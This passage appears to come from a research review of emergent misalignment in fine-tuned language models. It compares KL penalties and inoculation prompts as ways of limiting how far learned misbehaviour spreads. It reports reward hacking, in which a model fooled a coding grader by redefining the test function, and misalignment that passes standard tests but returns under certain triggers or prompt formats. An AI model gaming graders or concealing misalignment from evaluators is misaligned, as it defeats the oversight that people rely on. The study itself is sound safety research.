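A penalty can also do the opposite and confine the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained the behaviour under one prompt and used a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions under the default prompt close to the original ones. The table gives the rates with and without the penalty. In the last two rows, the training data were risky financial advice and the test questions were unrelated to finance.

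| Behaviour, model and training prompt | Under the training prompt: without, with | Under other prompts: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins, Qwen3-4B, "helpful assistant" | 56.0%, 61.0% | 39.4%, 4.5% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-4B, "helpful assistant" | 69.0%, 74.2% | 69.5%, 10.7% |
| Broad misalignment, Llama-3.1-8B, a random code | 60.7%, 61.3% | 49.3%, 4.6% |
| Broad misalignment, Llama-3.1-8B, a homunculus persona | 67.0%, 61.1% | 27.7%, 2.4% |

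The behaviour largely disappeared under prompts that the penalty didn't cover, which fits the idea of a shared default. The rates changed little under the training prompt, so a test with that prompt alone would miss a large difference between the two routes.

The penalty confined the misalignment to the training prompt, whereas Soligo and colleagues' penalty confined it to the training topic. Under the training prompt, the financial models were still misaligned on questions unrelated to finance.

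### Inoculation prompts

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, limited the spread of an unwanted trait by requesting it in a system prompt added to the training examples. They left the answers unchanged and removed the prompt for testing. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

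They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contained insecure code, reward hacking and, in the mildest case, unpopular tastes in art and music. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. For insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden errors reduced misalignment, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not.

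Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour in general. Preventive steering relies on the same logic, which could also explain why insecure code framed as educational didn't cause emergent misalignment in the original experiments.

In a further test, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, as the explanation predicts. "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals, and the team doesn't explain why.

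The persona hierarchy offers another explanation, since a malicious persona is presumably far from the default one. The two explanations lead to different predictions about prompts that are unusual but unrelated to the trait. Such prompts shouldn't help if the benefit comes from reducing surprise, and Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless trigger string didn't. They may help if distance from the default persona matters, and the homunculus prompt did confine misalignment more than the random code did, even without a penalty. Both factors could contribute. Training on the same data under prompts matched for distance, only some of which describe the trait, would help to distinguish their effects.

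Inoculation was less successful in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems, using a grader that the model could fool by redefining the test function. After ordinary GRPO, the model hacked the reward in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. When they trained the model with a prompt that encouraged the exploit, the model still hacked in 39.1% of answers under the prompt that forbade hacking. With no system prompt, the rate was 23.3%, but it varied greatly between runs.

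The KL penalty on default behaviour reduced hacking to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. It also stopped the behaviour under the training prompt, which it did not do in supervised training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model rarely tried the exploit, so reinforcement learning had little to reward, whereas supervised examples demonstrate the behaviour directly.

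### What matched behaviour can show

If two models respond differently to the same inputs by more than chance would explain, they have learned different functions. To attribute the difference to the training method, a researcher also needs to know how much runs of the same method differ, because fine-tuned copies of BERT could rely on different shortcuts even when only the random seed changed.

A match is harder to interpret. Suppose neither of two models misbehaves on any of 300 independently chosen prompts. For each model, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on less than about 1% of prompts of that kind, but its rate on other kinds of prompts could be higher. Two models can also score equally on the training task even though one has lost more of its other abilities. For example, a model lost general knowledge when trained with evolution strategies but kept it when trained with GRPO.

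Whether a test detects misalignment can depend on its prompts. Inoculated models gave few misaligned answers under ordinary test conditions, but Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with a short system prompt about code. (They give it as "You write secure code" in one passage and "You write insecure code" in another.) *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem with two other remedies, mixing harmless data into the training set and training on helpful and harmless answers afterwards. Models could pass standard tests and still be broadly misaligned when the context contained certain triggers. These triggers can be hard to predict, so adding more ordinary questions to a test may not reveal them.

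Even the format of a question can affect how harmless a model's answers are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a coding model trained on insecure code scored 96.6 out of 100 for harmlessness on a JSON version of a question about making a quick buck, but 73.7 on a version with a different template.

The judge's criteria can also hide a difference between models. Mukherjee and colleagues scored about 547,000 answers with their own criteria for unsafe advice, which flagged 25.4% of them, and with the standard criteria for emergent misalignment, which flagged 4.3%. On DIY questions, models trained on bad medical advice differed from those trained on good advice by 34 to 96 percentage points under the unsafe-advice criteria, but by no more than 10 points under the standard ones. The estimated slopes were broadly similar under both, so the relation between topics depended less on the criteria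 than the rates of flagged answers did.

Two models can also misbehave at the same rate but on different prompts. If each misbehaves on 20% of prompts, they may fail on the same prompts or on entirely different ones. If their failures were unrelated, both would misbehave on only about 4% of prompts. Measuring this overlap requires comparing the models prompt by prompt.
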